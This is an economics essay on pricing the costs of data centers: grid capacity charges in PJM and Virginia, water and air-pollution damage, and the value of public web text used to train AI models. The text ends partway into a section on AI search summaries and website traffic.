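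The capacity must be new for this to work. In October, Google agreed to buy power from Constellation, which owns nuclear plants. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investment newsletter, reports that the deal includes 890 megawatts from upgrades to existing reactors and 2,700 megawatts from the existing fleet. Only the 890 megawatts add capacity to the grid. Reserving the other 2,700 for Google leaves everyone else to find power elsewhere. PJM's proposal would have counted only new capacity.

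Gayed divides Constellation's $4.3 billion investment by 890 megawatts and finds that the cost per megawatt equals about 41 years of capacity payments at the capped price. A nuclear plant earns most of its money by selling energy, so capacity payments don't have to cover the whole cost, and the 41-year figure doesn't mean that no one could build at that price.

A data center that is cut off first gives up computing instead of paying a charge in dollars. This suits a company that can postpone a training run until the next morning, but it could be very costly for one that runs a hospital's records. PJM would have cut off new data centers before calling on customers who had agreed to use less power in exchange for payment. If a factory would stop work for $500 per megawatt-hour and a data center would lose $5,000, cutting off the data center first wastes $4,500 per megawatt-hour. Coase would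 point out that the two could do better by making a deal. Backup generators at the data center reduce the waste, but they add fuel costs and air pollution.

The plan also left open who would pay for these cuts. According to Chilsen (2026), of the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, data centers could have received compensation for them, and each state would have decided which customers paid. Households might then have paid data centers to use less power, which is close to the opposite of what the group wanted. The group still welcomed the plan, mainly because it would take these data centers out of the capacity auction. Chilsen argues that PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for a data center if it is going to cut that data center's power during a shortage.

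FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its proposed registry of such customers, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog.

Even if the objection about authority holds, states could write such a rule themselves, because they regulate retail customers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large customers to share in power cuts during shortages. The objection about discrimination is harder to answer. On the hottest afternoon of the year, a megawatt used by an old factory strains the grid as much as one used by a new data center, so a corrective charge would apply to both. In its filing, PJM (2026) argued that large new customers belong in a class of their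 own, and that the rule would apply only in years when those without new capacity caused a shortfall. It also noted that another grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool, lets some large customers connect early if they accept cuts until enough power plants or lines are ready.

PJM's other plan for new supply, a special purchase of capacity known as the reliability backstop, has also been delayed. PJM had planned to take offers from September 30. FERC accepted the plan the day before but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Gayed puts the average price limit at $555 per megawatt per day, compared with $325 in the latest regular auction. If new data centers pay for the backstop, it works much like a requirement to bring their own capacity, except that PJM buys it for them. If all customers pay,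 households will help pay for expensive new plants built to serve data centers.

Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that in November PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. That could make it easier to match a data center with a plant, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone pay for the plant.

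### The December auction

With the August plan mostly gone, PJM prepared to hold its next auction, for June 2029 through May 2030, with data centers still in the demand forecast. On November 27, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone the auction. As of December 7, FERC had not decided (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

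The advocates say the auction would lock in costs for data centers that may never be built, and that FERC might not be able to fix this later with refunds or a new auction. They want a separate auction for data center demand. According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM answered that this was too big a change to settle in an emergency case begun less than two weeks before the auction. It also said that uncertainty about data centers was like the other uncertainties in any forecast. The chair of PJM's board warned that removing data center demand could leave the region with too little capacity.

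PJM's comparison of this with ordinary forecasting errors is weak, because developers, unlike households, may request power in more than one place for a single project. Its concern about reliability is stronger. Buying too much capacity makes customers overpay for a year, but buying too little could cause blackouts if the data centers open and no one has the right to cut off their power. FERC has just refused to approve PJM's rule for such cutoffs.

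A smaller forecast might also save less than the advocates hope. Liu notes that FERC has limited the price in this auction to between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt per day. According to Gayed, the last auction hit its price cap and still ended 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. Removing two or three thousand megawatts of doubtful demand from that auction's forecast would probably have changed neither the price nor the amount PJM bought, because PJM was already short at the highest price it could pay. The market monitor's rerun, which removed all the data centers, showed a much larger effect.

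A separate auction for data centers could keep the price down for households, but PJM would have to keep old plants out of it. In the hypothetical example, data centers would pay $300 for their 10 units and everyone else would pay $150 for theirs, so the owner of an old plant would much rather sell to the data centers. If old plants left the regular auction to do so, the price there would rise. Households would also be paying less than the cost of the last unit of capacity, which gives them less reason to save power at peak times. A legislature may accept that in return for lower bills.

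### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

PJM drew much of its August plan from a promise technology companies had already made. In March 2026, the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the new power supplies they need and pay the full cost. By July, 282 utilities, cooperatives and data center companies had joined, along with 23 governors, according to PJM. The 38 data center companies include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

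If the companies kept this promise in full, it would address most of data centers' effect on the capacity price. They would pay for new plants themselves, and other customers wouldn't have to bid against them for existing ones. The promise also has advantages over a rule, because it took effect without years of hearings and applies in every state, regardless of the grid operator or utility.

It is much less clear that anyone can enforce the pledge. Under a tariff, a utility can bill a customer, draw on the customer's collateral, or sue. A household has no contract with Google or Meta about power plants, and it would struggle to show how much of its bill came from a company's failure to build one. Breaking the pledge could still hurt a company's reputation, or its chances of getting a permit from a governor who also signed.

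The pledge's wording also leaves room for argument. Companies may buy from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and people will disagree about what is additive. Paying to keep open an old plant that was about to close adds capacity compared with what would have happened, but the owner of any old plant can say that it was about to close. PJM's summary of its plan cites the companies' commitment to "electric and community resilience" in support of cutting their power first. Chilsen reads PJM's filing as saying that the pledge also obliges the companies to give up compensation for those cuts, but a company that wanted the money could easily read the pledge another way.

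Regulators can make the promise binding by writing it into a contract. In Indiana, for example, NiSource, which owns a utility there, set up a separate company to supply power for large customers and protect the utility's other customers from the cost. FERC approved the power sales between the two in November, according to the Troutman Energy Report. If a data center then breaks its promise, a court can enforce the contract. The protection still depends on the terms, since a ten-year contract can strand a plant built to last forty years.

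### Virginia's tax per kilowatt-hour

Virginia has taken the simplest approach. Since July 1, 2026, data centers there have owed the state 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, says the tax ends on July 1, 2028, and exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services. The tax also covers electricity that data centers generate themselves, including from wind and solar.

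A data center that draws 500 megawatts all year uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours, so it owes about $48 million. But the state can keep only $600 million a year from all data centers combined, and it refunds anything above that in proportion to each customer's electricity use. Data centers reach the cap when together they use about 54.5 terawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of about 6,200 megawatts.

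Above the cap, an operator's net bill is $600 million times its share of the electricity. The more the industry uses, the less each kilowatt-hour costs:

| Total use by data centers | Tax collected | Tax refunded | Net rate per kWh | Net bill for 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh | $440 million | none | 1.10 cents | $48 million |
| 54.5 TWh | $600 million | none | 1.10 cents | $48 million |
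| 80 TWh | $880 million | $280 million | 0.75 cents | $33 million |
| 110 TWh | $1,210 million | $610 million | 0.55 cents | $24 million |

(The table assumes that operators who generate their own power get refunds on the same terms as everyone else.)

This is a strange way to charge for scarce capacity, because strain on the grid normally grows with demand. Above the cap, the industry as a whole pays nothing extra for using more. An operator that opens another data center pays more, but its rivals pay less. If total use is 80 terawatt-hours and an operator adds a 500-megawatt data center, the net rate for everyone falls from 0.75 cents to 0.71.

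Virginia's tax rate is also the same at every hour. A data center that turns off one megawatt during the 100 tightest hours of the year saves $1,100 in tax, and it would save the same amount by doing so for 100 nighttime hours when the grid has plenty of room. PJM's latest auction price is about $119,000 per megawatt for a year. A charge at that price, based on demand in the 100 tightest hours, could therefore save the data center about a hundred times as much for cutting back in those hours.

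A data center next to an idle line also pays the same rate as one that requires miles of new transmission. The power source doesn't affect the rate either, which Greenberg Traurig finds surprising because critics of data centers often complain about emissions. One good reason to tax self-supplied power is that operators could otherwise escape the tax by building their own gas plants. But a single rate can't charge correctly for both grid capacity and pollution. A data center that never uses the grid takes none of its capacity, so a capacity charge should exempt it whether it runs on solar or gas. A pollution charge should exempt it only if it runs on solar, because burning gas on site still pollutes the air.

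The tax makes the most sense as a way to raise money. Greenberg Traurig thinks that legislators wanted just enough to balance the budget and weren't trying to discourage data centers, because otherwise they wouldn't have included a cap and an end date. The money doesn't go to the customers who pay for extra lines or higher capacity prices. (At $11 per megawatt-hour, the rate happens to match the market monitor's estimate of what data centers add to wholesale power costs through capacity charges, but a household sees none of it on its electricity bill.)

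Virginia chose this tax instead of ending its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Maine has repealed a similar tax break, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs. Ending the exemption would mostly cost operators that are still buying equipment, while the electricity tax also applies to those that filled their buildings years ago. By keeping the exemption, Virginia still lowers the cost of building a data center and, for two years, raises the cost of running one. A developer planning to open a site in 2029 has little reason to worry about the tax unless it expects legislators to renew it.

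### Signs of a badly set charge

A stranded plant or line is the clearest sign that data centers paid too little or promised too little. Regulators usually learn this only when a utility asks to recover the cost from its other customers. They can check for the risk earlier by comparing the years left on a data center's contract with the remaining life of the equipment. Securitization, which the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission lists among the available tools, can reduce the interest on a stranded cost. The utility sells bonds to pay off the cost, but customers still have to repay the bonds.

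Charges can also be too high. Suppose that serving a data center from the grid has an incremental cost of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility charges 10, and the data center can generate its own power from gas for 8. The data center will build the gas plant, although the grid could have supplied the power for a cent less per kilowatt-hour. If it uses 500 megawatts all year, that wastes about $44 million. Other customers also lose the 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $131 million a year, that the data center would have paid toward the cost of the existing grid.

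A rush to build gas plants on site would therefore be a warning that the charge may be too high, but not proof, because some developers generate their own power to avoid waiting years for a connection. A 2025 Utah law lets very large customers seek their own supply if the utility can't serve them without major upgrades, according to Lindemann and Haynes. In such cases, on-site power may be the cheaper choice for everyone except the people harmed by the exhaust. A regulator can tell whether the charge or the wait is driving the choice by checking whether developers still choose gas where they could connect right away.

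Connection requests are inflated, probably because developers pay too little to make them. The problem can be large. Analysts think PJM's special purchase could shrink by about 90% now that utilities have lowered their forecasts. A deposit that developers lose if they drop out would discourage speculative requests, and its size should reflect what the utility spends or reserves because of the request. A flat fee of $100,000 might deter a small company but not one planning to spend $10 billion.

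PJM's new registry may help, because it will record the size, location and opening date of each large customer. But if a developer asks three utilities for power and plans to build only one project, the registry will show three. To count them as one, PJM would also need to know who is behind each request and how many of the projects the developer intends to build.

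## Estimating the cost of water and air pollution

A data center that pays for every power line and power plant it needs can still impose two costs on other people. It may evaporate water that somebody else wanted, and the plants that power it may pollute the air. The air pollution probably costs far more in dollars, although water gets much of the attention when communities oppose a data center.

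### Which water, and how much

A withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source. Consumption is the part that doesn't return to the source, mostly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, Pacific Institute, 2026) compiles figures for 65 facilities around the world, mostly from company reports. Average withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million. The median was 121,000, nearly seven times what a large office building uses. Among the 36 facilities that reported both withdrawals and consumption, the median facility consumed 74% of what it withdrew. The average for US public water supplies is about 12%, because most household water goes down a drain and eventually back to a river.

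Most of the water consumed for data centers evaporates in cooling the power plants that supply their electricity. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (Gaster, 2026), a paper for a technology policy think tank, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons on site in 2023 and that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion.

The second figure is unreliable because it includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would happen without data centers. Gaster gives an average of 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for steam plants, about 40% of the laboratory's rate. Using Gaster's average would reduce the 211 billion gallons to less than 90 billion. Power plants also rarely use drinking water, so adding the water they use to water from a town's mains combines two different resources.

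A newer study of on-site water use, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses company reports to estimate that US data centers withdrew 68–79 million gallons a day in 2024, or 25–29 billion over the year. If cooling efficiency does not improve, it projects withdrawals of 80–150 billion gallons in 2030. That would be about 1% of what public water systems withdraw now, but 4–7% of what their customers consume.

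### Why a gallon is too cheap in a dry basin

Water rates generally leave out scarcity because utilities often pay little or nothing for the water itself. In western states, the first person to claim water has the first right to it, and in eastern states, landowners beside a river can make "reasonable" use of it. Neither rule makes users pay what the water would be worth to whoever would otherwise use it.

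The external cost of using a gallon of water depends on the basin, even when the price is the same. It can be almost zero in a wet basin, because other users still have plenty. The cost can be large in a dry basin, where a farmer may leave a field unplanted or a city may have to build a desalination plant as a result.

For example, one data center in Iowa consumed a billion gallons in 2024, according to Truthout's *Data centers consume massive amounts of water*. In Tucson, Arizona, the city's rules for large users start at about 7.5 million gallons a month. A data center that withdrew exactly that much and consumed 74% of it would consume 66 million gallons a year. Suppose that 1,000 gallons left in the basin are worth 10 cents in Iowa and $6 in Tucson (both values are invented):

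| | Water consumed per year | External cost | Bill at the two sites' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1,000 million gallons | $100,000 | $465,000 |
| Tucson | 66 million gallons | $396,000 | $31,000 |

The Iowa data center consumes 15 times as much water as the Tucson center but does about a quarter of the harm. If the charge were based on the two centers' average harm per gallon, the Iowa center would pay for nearly five times the harm it does, and the Tucson center would pay for only 8% of its harm.

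Even an accurate average per query has the same flaw, because it doesn't show whether the water came from Iowa or Arizona. Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.26 milliliters of water on site, about five drops. Submer, a company that sells cooling systems, says credible estimates for various models differ more than a thousandfold.

Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, object that these figures are just a building's total water use divided by its output, and that one more routine task draws no extra water. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because chips give off more heat when they work harder, and on a hot day the cooling system may evaporate more water to remove that heat. But the effect of one prompt is too small to measure.

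Yearly totals of water use can be misleading even where water is plentiful, because pipes and treatment plants have to be big enough for the hottest day. Han and colleagues describe a planned data center in Wisconsin with an expected use of about 23,000 gallons on an average day but a request for up to 700,000. In Iowa, West Des Moines Water Works announced in 2022 that it would consider new data center projects only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

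Like a substation, the extra pipes are an incremental cost that other customers bear only if the data center doesn't pay. Han and colleagues value the new capacity that US data centers will need by 2030 at $7–58 billion if cooling doesn't become more efficient. Some developers already pay for such work. One company has pledged up to $400 million for water systems near its Louisiana campus, which it says will use only surplus water. But in Newton County, Georgia, upgrades for industrial demand and other growth could raise local water rates by 33% in two years without outside funding.

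### Saving water can cost power

Data centers can save water by using more electricity. Evaporation removes heat with little electricity, while dry cooling blows air over something like a large car radiator and needs more power, especially on hot days. According to company disclosures reviewed by Han and colleagues, water cooling reduces electricity use by 25–35%, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year is smaller. At two Nevada data centers owned by the same company, the one that relied mainly on non-evaporative cooling used 6–10% more electricity for the same amount of computing.

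Suppose an Arizona data center uses 800,000 megawatt-hours of electricity and evaporates 300 million gallons of water a year. Dry cooling would save that water but increase the data center's electricity use by 8%, or 64,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour, power plants would evaporate 30 million gallons to supply the extra power, so the net saving would be 270 million gallons. Muller's estimate of pollution damage in Arizona is $80 per megawatt-hour, so the extra power would cause about $5.1 million in damage. Counting only external costs, dry cooling would be better for society if the water were worth more than about $19 per 1,000 gallons to its next user.

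That is a high value even for a desert, although the answer would change if the extra power came from new solar panels. If a city charges for water while the state ignores air pollution, data centers could be pushed toward dry cooling in places where it does more harm than good. Dry cooling also adds to electricity demand on the hottest afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

New equipment may make the choice easier. According to Gaster, Nvidia's latest AI systems can run on cooling liquid as warm as 113°F, which dry coolers can provide with almost no water, even in warm climates. But a data center with closed-loop cooling inside the building may still use a water-based system outside it. Han and colleagues describe a new data center in Indiana that recirculates water through its servers, but whose owner has reserved 8 million gallons a day to cool the facility in extreme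 heat.

### Muller's estimate of pollution damage

Muller's 2026 study starts with the location and power use of about 2,800 operating US data centers, which it estimated used 251 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. For each data center, Muller multiplied its computers' power use by a factor for cooling and other overhead, by the 8,760 hours in a year, and by a load factor of 55% to allow for unused capacity.

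The second step converts electricity into emissions. Muller assigned each data center to a grid region and used that region's average emissions per megawatt-hour. The average includes wind, solar and nuclear plants as well as those that burn fuel.

A model called AP4 then estimates how these emissions change the level of fine particles in every county, and how many people die early as a result:

**Extra deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added particles))**

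Here β measures how strongly particles raise the risk of death, and Muller took it from a long-running study of American adults. Suppose a county of a million people has 10,000 deaths a year, β is 0.006, and data centers add 0.01 micrograms of particles per cubic meter of air. The formula gives 0.6 extra deaths a year. Muller values each death at about $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. The damage would be about $6 million a year.

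For greenhouse gases, Muller used the social cost of carbon, the present value of all future harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The main estimate uses $190 a ton.

The damage comes to $24.6 billion a year, of which $20.0 billion is from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. About four-fifths of the total is therefore climate damage, which will fall on people all over the world, mostly in the future, although a Fortune article, Bove (2026), *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, refers to the whole sum as health costs. The air pollution harms people far from the data centers as well as their neighbors, because particles travel a long way. The counties with the most health damage contain large cities.

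Dividing $24.6 billion by 251 terawatt-hours gives 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour: 8.0 cents for greenhouse gases and 1.8 cents for local pollution. (One of Muller's tables prints a national figure equal to 10.1 cents, but another agrees with the division.) The same calculation for Muller's alternative assumptions gives:

| Assumption | Annual damage | Damage per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $24.6 billion | 9.8 cents |
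| Carbon at $50 a ton | $9.9 billion | 3.9 cents |
| Particles more deadly | $30.7 billion | 12.2 cents |
| Load factor of 75% | $33.6 billion | 9.8 cents |

The load factor changes the national total but not the damage per kilowatt-hour, so it doesn't matter for setting a charge. The price of carbon matters most. Both carbon prices come from the Biden administration, two years apart, and part of the gap comes from discounting harm to future generations at different rates. Someone who rejects the $190 price can still use the rest of Muller's work, because the 1.8 cent cost of local pollution doesn't depend on the price of carbon.

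Air pollution damage also varies by location. It is 15.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in Iowa, 8.0 in Arizona and 6.6 in Oregon. A company that moved a data center from Tucson to Iowa to save desert water would nearly double its air pollution damage.

The total also covers more than AI. It includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use 51 terawatt-hours. The other data centers use about 200 terawatt-hours, close to the 192 that Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate for 2024 in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which also excludes cryptocurrency. Muller attributes only $3.7 billion of the damage to AI, using a 2025 estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centers' energy use. AI's share has probably grown since then. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, mainly because of AI. At 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the damage would be about $64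 billion a year, though a cleaner grid would reduce it.

Water use costs much less per kilowatt-hour than air pollution. AI data centers consume about 1.8 liters of water on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, according to an estimate cited by Cooley and Shimabuku. Even at the invented Tucson value of $6 per 1,000 gallons, that water costs 0.3 cents. Water for the power plant would add about another 0.3 cents.

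### The case that the problem is small or misnamed

Gaster stresses that data centers, including the power plants that serve them, account for less than 1% of US water consumption. That is good evidence that AI isn't draining the country's water, but a national figure doesn't measure the effect on a town in a dry basin. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis which found that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

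Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all report buying enough renewable electricity to match their annual use. Neither Muller's estimate nor the Berkeley laboratory's water figure accounts for these purchases. As with grid capacity, the companies deserve some credit only if their contracts led to a plant that would not otherwise have been built. Even a new solar farm can't supply a data center at midnight without batteries, so matching annual use doesn't eliminate the damage. Gaster suggests that regulators ask whether the renewable supply is physically deliverable or only contractual.

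Companies make similar promises about water. Omaar and Pasricha report that Google's projects to restore wetlands and improve irrigation replaced 64% of the water the company consumed, up from 18% a year earlier. Replacing water can offset the harm if it returns to the same basin when people there need it, but it doesn't enlarge a town's treatment plant.

The strongest objection is that charges should apply to all polluters, not only AI. Omaar and Pasricha want better measurement and pricing of resources instead of limits on AI, and Gaster wants the same water rules for all large industrial users. Pigou's reasoning supports them. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from powering a chatbot or an aluminum smelter. Taxing only the chatbot would give the smelter no reason to cut its emissions, and could shift work from AI to people whose offices also run on dirty power.

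A general price can still reflect what makes data centers unusual. If a city charges for each gallon evaporated and for use on the hottest day, a data center will pay more than a hotel that withdraws the same amount over the year, and a factory with the same pattern of use will pay the same as the data center. The case for charging only data centers is mostly political, because a legislature that would never tax everyone's carbon might agree to tax data centers' carbon.

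Muller also compares the damage with what AI might add to the economy. If AI raises US output by 0.5%, the damage linked to AI is about 2.4% of the gain. That is a good reason not to ban AI data centers, but it doesn't justify leaving their pollution unpriced, because any computing worth its full cost would still go ahead under a corrective charge.

### Charging for water

Under scarcity pricing, a customer pays the cost of delivery plus the value of the water to its next user. If delivery costs $4 per 1,000 gallons and the water is worth $6 to someone else in a dry July, the price is $10 that month and falls to $4 in a wet spring. Ideally, the $6 applies only to water that evaporates, so a utility would need to meter the water a customer sends to the sewer as well as the water it receives.

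Rates that rise with use are a common but rough substitute. In Louisville, Colorado, a commercial customer with a six-inch meter pays $3.84 per 1,000 gallons for the first 1.28 million gallons a month and $11.71 per 1,000 for use above 3.2 million, according to the city's *Adopted Water, Sewer and Stormwater Rates* (2026). At these rates, the median data center in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample would pay about $30,000 a month. This gives big customers a strong reason to save water, but a gallon evaporated by a small business depletes the basin as much as a gallon evaporated by a data center.

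Tucson charges a fee for the water resource itself. City of Tucson's *Notice of Intent to Adjust Water Rates and Fees* lists a 2026 increase in the fee for water from the Central Arizona Project, the canal that brings in Colorado River water. The fee is now $240 for the smallest meter and $51,600 for the largest. Because it depends on meter size, a customer can't reduce it by evaporating less. The fee is also low. If a customer with the largest meter used 90 million gallons a year and paid the fee every year, it would come to 57 cents per 1,000 gallons.

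Tucson responded to data centers mainly with a permit rule. In August 2025, after a dispute over a proposed data center called Project Blue, the city council passed *Ordinance No. 12188* (City of Tucson, 2025), which requires new customers using more than 7.5 million gallons of water a month to submit a conservation plan. Before that, a company with zoning approval could get almost unlimited city water, according to The Copper Courier (2025). The council later voted 6–1 to make large data centers prove that they have enough water and energy, according to a Water Education Foundation news digest. Minnesota passed a similar law in 2025 that requires its natural resources department to evaluate large data center projects before they apply for water permits, with stricter review in stressed watersheds.

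Water is a small part of a data center's costs, so a modest price on it may not keep a project that uses a lot of water out of a dry valley. A permit requirement can, but once the permit is granted, the owner has no reason to cut water use further.

Some communities may prefer to require data centers to use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. Koomey and Schmidt (2026) judge its environmental effects to be much smaller than those of other sources in *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*. This is clearest where a city would otherwise send the wastewater out to sea. If the wastewater would otherwise feed a river or refill an aquifer, people downstream lose whatever the data center evaporates, so a scarcity charge should still apply.

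Impact fees cover the separate cost of pipes and treatment plants. Mesa, Arizona, adopted a *Water and Wastewater Capacity Fee* in December 2025 that applies to every new or enlarged connection, not only those for data centers. Such a fee should depend on peak demand. Han and colleagues' range for the value of new capacity works out to about $10–40 per gallon of daily capacity. At $20, the Wisconsin data center would pay $14 million for its 700,000-gallon peak. A fee based on its average use would be only $460,000, and other customers might have to make up the difference.

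Better data would help set all these charges. The governors of Virginia, New Jersey and California vetoed bills that would have required data centers to report their water use. Seven of the world's twenty largest operators publish no figure for water use per kilowatt-hour, and others don't all measure it the same way, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), which Amazon's cloud business funded.

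### Charging for emissions

The simplest way to charge for greenhouse gases is to make each power plant pay for every ton it emits. At $190 a ton, a coal plant that emits one ton per megawatt-hour would owe 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant that emits 0.4 tons would owe 7.6 cents, and a solar farm would owe nothing. Grid operators would then use the cleaner plants more, and data centers would have a reason to run flexible work when the power is clean. Where plants already buy carbon permits, the charge should cover only the damage that the permit price does not.

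A charge for local pollution also has to vary by place, because a ton of soot does more harm upwind of Houston than in an empty part of Wyoming. The charge should cover generators at the data center too. Bove cites a study, commissioned by a Virginia environmental group, that estimated the health damage from one data center with on-site power at $53–99 million a year.

States have done much less about emissions than about water. Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour is about an eighth of the damage Muller estimates there, and it doesn't reward cleaner power.

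## Putting a value on public data

A forum post remains available after a company trains a model on it, whereas water and clean air can be used up. This difference helps explain why estimates of what AI companies owe for public text range from nothing to more than some of them earn in a year.

### Three values for one forum

An analyst can value text by what it would cost to write again, by what buyers pay for comparable text, or by what it adds to a model's performance. Suppose the housing forum from the lease example holds 50 million words by 10,000 people. The three methods might give these results:

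| Method | Question it answers | Value of the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | What would it cost to write this much text from scratch? | $107,000 |
| Market price | What can the owner get for it today? | $20,000 |
| Added performance | What would the model lose without it? | Nothing, if another forum covers the same law |

The $107,000 figure, about $11 per writer, is based on the low wage and fast typing speed that Kandpal and Raffel (2025) assume in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. The other two values are invented, but all three could be correct at once.

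Market prices for data are hard to interpret because a buyer may also be paying for fast access, regular updates, or protection from a lawsuit. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, yet *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have signed paid-access deals. These companies are mostly paying for delivery. Market prices also come from owners who can negotiate, such as large publishers, so these prices are a poor guide to the value of the rest of the web.

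Measuring added performance means removing some text, training the model again, and comparing the results. Even if retraining were free, overlapping sources would cause trouble. Imagine that a model earns $10 million a year from tenancy questions and could learn everything it needs from either of two forums. Removing one forum costs nothing, so a test of one forum at a time values each at zero. Removing both costs $10 million. (Jamison's water company had a similar problem with its two adjacent neighborhoods.)

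The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each forum adds across every order in which the developer could have added the forums. With two forums, whichever comes first adds $10 million and the other adds nothing, so each gets $5 million. With 20 forums, an exact answer requires the model's results for more than a million combinations. Approximations exist, but Kandpal and Raffel consider many of them impractical for large models, and those that need the least computation probably too inaccurate for deciding whom to pay.

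### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel chose replacement cost and applied it to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Developers often disclose how much text they used but not what it was, so the calculation ignores quality:

**Replacement cost = number of words ÷ words written per hour × hourly wage**

They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token averages about 0.75 words in English. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed about 11.25 trillion words. Writing them would take 6.25 billion hours and cost about $24 billion.

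For the models in the study, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. Training costs include hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train, the paper gives 6,000, which is outside the range in its own abstract. The ratio depends on the price of computing as well as the amount of text. If training costs fell by half, the ratio would double even if the amount of text stayed the same.

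The assumed wage is very low, and the assumed speed of thirty words a minute leaves almost no time to think. At that rate, Kandpal and Raffel would have written their paper in about two hours, but they say in a footnote that it took considerably longer. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition, or about 80 cents a word, not counting printing. At that price, 11.25 trillion words would cost $9 trillion.

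The estimate is less conservative about quantity, because it assumes that a developer who had to pay for text would still buy as much. Kandpal and Raffel cite research finding that training on the same text four times gives only slightly worse results than training on new text each time. A developer could then buy a quarter as much and pay $6 billion instead of $24 billion. It could also start with public-domain and openly licensed collections, some of which contain trillions of words. Replacing everything a model was trained on can therefore cost much more than making a model that is nearly as good.

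Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue at eight of them and 100% at three. The comparison is out of date because it uses revenues from before 2026. A $24 billion dataset would take all the revenue of a company that brings in $24 billion a year, but less than 10% of revenue at any company that brings in more than $240 billion, as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft now do.

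Even with current revenues, this comparison overstates the burden. It sets the whole cost of the text against one year's revenue, although a company can use the same text for several years and several models. It also assumes each company pays separately for much the same public web. If ten companies each paid $24 billion, they would pay $240 billion for text that cost $24 billion to write. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2.4 billion.

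### Why a replacement cost isn't a debt

Kandpal and Raffel call their figure an estimate of the compensation that companies owe to writers. But the figure is a replacement cost, which measures what it would take to produce the text again, and training doesn't destroy the text. Similarly, rebuilding Pigou's lighthouse might cost millions, but the keeper spends nothing extra when one more ship passes.

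Most people also wrote their posts for other reasons, such as helping a stranger, selling a product or winning an argument. Those reasons were enough to make them write, and a company that copies a post years later doesn't add to the effort of writing it. The unpaid cost of reading old text is therefore close to zero in the adjusted cost advantage, for both AI and the paralegal.

Kandpal and Raffel raise a version of this objection themselves. If a software engineer reads a blog post, uses it to make their company's product faster and gets a raise, few people would think the engineer owes the blogger a share. The comparison is imperfect because the engineer visited the blog and may have become a subscriber or a client, while a chatbot that learned from the same post can answer thousands of people who will never see the blog.

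Writers may still deserve a share of the profits, but the case for that doesn't depend on whether the text would cost $24 billion or $24 million to replace.

Paying for data doesn't have to limit its use. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model companies that collect data about their customers. The data is nonrival, meaning many companies could use it at once, but the company that owns it may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor. Letting customers own the data works better in the model, because they can sell it to many companies while holding some back for privacy.

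In their model, however, data is a by-product of purchases and keeps coming as long as people shop. A forum answer takes effort, and its author can stop writing. Site owners can also block AI crawlers. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) warns that these efforts may also shut out researchers and web archives, which wastes a nonrival resource.

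### Lost visits and lost writing

The best evidence on lost visits comes from Google's AI Overviews, which answer a question above the usual search results. Google made them standard in the US in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

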